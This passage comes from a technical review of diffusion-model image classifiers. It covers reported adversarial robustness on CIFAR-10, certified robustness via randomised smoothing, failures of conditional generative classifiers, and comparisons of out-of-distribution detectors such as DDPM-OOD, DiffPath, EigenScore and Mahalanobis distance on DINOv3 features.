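Later tests cast doubt on that conclusion. They put likelihood maximisation in front of an ordinary classifier, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 55 per cent when the attack used approximate gradients and 18 per cent when it used gradients through the whole procedure, compared with the published 71.68 per cent. These tests didn't include the diffusion classifier, so the combined system might be more robust. But likelihood maximisation accounts for the whole 40-point gain over the plain diffusion classifier, so the combined system's 75.67 per cent is probably too high.

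Other high scores have a similar weakness. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for Stable Diffusion 2.0 used as a classifier without further training. AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, as *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that averaging over noise also substantially lowered the robust accuracy of classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features.

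### Guaranteed robustness

Robust accuracy measured by attacking a classifier can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this by proving that no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change the classifier's answer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually as its input changes, because the classifier averages its errors over Gaussian noise. This argument can't certify any perturbation longer than 0.39, and the average certified length was only 0.156.

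They got longer certificates from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the certified length is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, R is 0.64. Because the vote is over noisy pictures, Chen and colleagues also had to derive a version of the diffusion classifier that accepts noisy inputs.

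On CIFAR-10, this version was certifiably correct on 82.2 per cent of pictures for perturbations up to a length of 0.25, on 70.7 per cent up to 0.5 and on 54.5 per cent up to 0.75. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so these certificates don't confirm the earlier score of 75.67 per cent. But they show that a diffusion classifier can have some robustness that no future attack will remove.

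Averaging over noise may also explain why two classifiers that use diffusion models performed so differently in the 2023 tests. The plain diffusion classifier, which averages denoising errors over random noise, had a robust accuracy of 35.94 per cent. SBGC, which instead calculates each class's likelihood from the probability flow equation, had a robust accuracy of zero. The two classifiers also use different networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

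### When likelihood and classification conflict

Generative classifiers can also fail badly. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained versions of Glow to model both pictures and their classes, hoping each model would either classify an attacked picture correctly or reject it for having low likelihood. The approach worked fairly well for handwritten digits but not for CIFAR-10.

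Part of the problem is that a picture's class contributes very little to its likelihood. Knowing which of ten classes a picture belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while a CIFAR-10 picture takes roughly 10,000 bits to describe. Training only for likelihood therefore rewards a model very little for separating the classes. A model trained this way classified 56.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and scored 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2 per cent but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per dimension. That adds about 200 bits per picture, far more than the class label can save.

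The same imbalance makes wrong labels hard to detect. One of ten classes gets a probability of 99.999 per cent if it leads the others by only about 20 bits. The likelihoods of ordinary pictures differ by much more than that, so a picture paired with the wrong class doesn't look like an outlier.

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the likelihood test together. Their most successful attack needs no gradients. It starts from a real picture of another class and moves towards the target picture while staying within the region that the model accepts as that other class. On CIFAR-10 it fooled both the classifier and the test every time, with perturbations no longer than 0.13. On digits it never succeeded, even when perturbations could be as long as 1.5.

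Blends of two pictures explain the difference. The researchers mixed pairs of pictures from different classes in varying proportions. Only 0.5 per cent of digit pairs had every blend pass the likelihood test. For CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same test rejected 21.4 per cent of real test photographs. An attack can therefore move from one CIFAR-10 class to another without crossing a region of low likelihood.

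To test whether image complexity was responsible, Fetaya and colleagues placed digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98 per cent of these images correctly, but the likelihood it assigned to blends again failed to drop. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, so the failure came from background detail unrelated to the class.

They also proved that an almost perfect generative classifier can still make confident mistakes that the likelihood test misses. Their example uses two classes in a space of many dimensions, and the following numbers illustrate how it works:

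- Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, with one millionth of its probability inside radius 1.
- Class B has one hundred-millionth of its probability inside radius 1 and the rest far away. A point inside radius 1 is therefore 100 times more likely to belong to A.
- The model is exactly right about B but spreads A evenly through the whole ball of radius 1.1. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 10⁻¹²⁷ of that ball's volume is inside radius 1, so the model confidently assigns points there to B.

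An attacker can move any point of A from the shell to the inner region with a change of about 0.1. The model then misclassifies the point and gives it a higher likelihood rather than a lower one. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the true distribution is only about 0.0001. High likelihood on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, though the proof doesn't show that models of real photographs must fail this way.

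### Three signals from the denoiser

A classifier always assigns a picture to one of its classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them, so it needs a separate test for unfamiliar pictures. Likelihood is an unreliable test because simple pictures can score too highly, but a diffusion model provides other signals.

Reconstruction error measures how much a picture changes when a model adds noise and removes it again. Graham and colleagues' detector, DDPM-OOD, does this at several noise levels and compares each result with the original using squared error and LPIPS. A related method, LMD, hides parts of a picture and has the model fill them in. The error should be larger for unfamiliar pictures because the model replaces lost detail with detail typical of its training data.

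Score size is the length of the estimated score, or equivalently of the noise estimate, usually summed over several noise levels. It should be larger for unfamiliar images because the score grows with distance from the training data. DiffPath also uses how quickly the noise estimate changes from one noise level to the next.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the spread of the clean pictures that could have produced a noisy one. An unfamiliar picture should leave the model less certain about the clean original, which would make this spread larger. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues of the covariance of the possible clean pictures, which are the variances along the directions of greatest uncertainty. Because this covariance is proportional to the derivatives of D, the method can estimate each eigenvalue from two denoised pictures:

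λ ≈ (σ² / 2c) · ‖D(x + cv) − D(x − cv)‖

where v is a direction of length 1 and c is a very small step. Repeated denoising finds the directions in which the output changes most. The method then compares the result at each noise level with the average for training pictures.

The Gaussian model shows how each signal can fail. The table gives the average value of each signal after one denoising step, for one component with variance 0.01 in the training pictures and added noise with σ = 0.1.

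| Deviation from the training mean | Squared reconstruction error | Squared noise estimate | Spread (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flatter than usual) | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 (typical) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 (unusually strong) | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.005 |

Reconstruction error and score size rise for the unusually strong pattern but fall for the flat one, so a smooth, unfamiliar picture can look more normal than a real photograph. For Gaussian data, the spread is the same for every input, so it doesn't respond to the deviation. EigenScore can work only because photographs aren't Gaussian or because the trained network differs from the ideal denoiser.

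Shoushtari and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that the spread must be larger on average for unfamiliar pictures. It shows that a denoiser trained on the wrong kind of picture makes larger errors than one trained on the right kind when both denoise the same pictures. A detector instead uses one denoiser to compare different pictures. House numbers might be easier to denoise than photographs, even for a network trained on photographs, because they contain less detail.

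### Detection results

In experiments by Shoushtari and colleagues, EigenScore had the highest average AUROC, but other methods did better on several pairs of collections. CIFAR-100, in the table, resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 other classes.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.896 |
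| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.652 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.683 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.998 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.869 |

EigenScore's clearest advantage was in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, two datasets with similar colours, textures and levels of detail, when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. It did much worse when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was unfamiliar, perhaps because a model trained on 100 classes also handles the CIFAR-10 classes well. DiffPath used one model trained on celebrity faces for every pair of datasets, which may be why it did worse than guessing when faces were the unfamiliar pictures.

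The largest eigenvalue contains most of the useful information. With the same settings for every pair, the average AUROC was 0.840 using only that eigenvalue, 0.834 using the largest three and 0.652 using the total denoising error. But EigenScore depends on good settings. With three eigenvalues, the AUROC for a CIFAR-100 model tested on celebrity faces was only 0.448, which means that it ranked the unfamiliar pictures as the more normal ones slightly more often than not. The AUROC rose to 0.700 in the main results, where the researchers had tuned the noise levels and the method of averaging on validation pictures.

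The noise level matters too. In the Gaussian model, the spread along each direction approaches the variance of the training pictures as σ grows, whatever the input. Shoushtari and colleagues give a different limit, σ² in every direction, but they also found in experiments that the eigenvalues became less informative at higher noise.

Results for the same detector also vary widely between papers. For a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers, Shoushtari and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for DDPM-OOD. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports 0.390, which is worse than guessing. Differences in the trained model or noise levels might explain the gap. Resizing images can also distort such tests by leaving traces that make one dataset easy to recognise. Barkley and colleagues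 avoid this by first shrinking all images to the lowest original resolution.

### Density in a pretrained feature space

Detectors can also work on features, the list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from a picture. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of vision networks trained without class labels, and kept its weights frozen. Their simplest detector fits one Gaussian to the features of the familiar pictures and calculates

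S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the feature list of the test picture, μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where familiar pictures vary little. A high value means a low density under the fitted Gaussian.

They compared it with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and calculates

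T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / (−∇·s(z))

where s is the score. For samples from a standard Gaussian, both parts of this ratio are close to the number of dimensions, so T is close to 1. ReSCOPED flags values that are uncommon among familiar pictures, whether they are too high or too low. This avoids the assumption that an unfamiliar picture must have a larger score.

| Detector | Input | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Average of 6 pairs |
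|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | Pixels | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.482 |
| DDPM-OOD | Pixels | 0.390 | 0.536 | 0.632 |
| DiffPath | Pixels | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Small DINOv3 features | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Large DINOv3 features | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| ReSCOPED | Large DINOv3 features | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.988 |

A single Gaussian fitted to good features did better on average than every pixel-based detector, and about as well as a diffusion model fitted to the same features. It also needed only one network evaluation per picture, compared with 350 for DDPM-OOD. On harder tests, with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar pictures, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.908 with the large network but only 0.714 and 0.700 with the small one.

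The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using features instead of pixels, because DINOv3 was trained on far more pictures than the pixel-based models were. Its training data may include many pictures resembling the "unfamiliar" ones in these tests, where "unfamiliar" only means unlike the pictures used to fit the detector.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) tested features from ResNet-18, a smaller network trained to classify the familiar pictures. They trained a diffusion model on these features and calculated likelihoods from its probability flow equation. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.933. By contrast, flows and diffusion models that work on pixels usually assign higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10.

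Across several collections, the average AUROC was 0.873 for pictures similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.917 for very different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.935 for the best of six established detectors. The averages fell to 0.522 and 0.638 when the familiar pictures came from 200 ImageNet classes. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features did better, at 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or trained too briefly to capture the features of 200 classes.

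Using the diffusion model as a classifier gave better results on ImageNet. This detector takes the five classes that ResNet-18 ranks highest for an image, calculates the diffusion model's error in denoising the image's features under each class, and converts the errors into probabilities. If no class stands out, it flags the image as unfamiliar. Its AUROCs on ImageNet were 0.809 and 0.857, below the best established detectors' 0.837 and 0.939.
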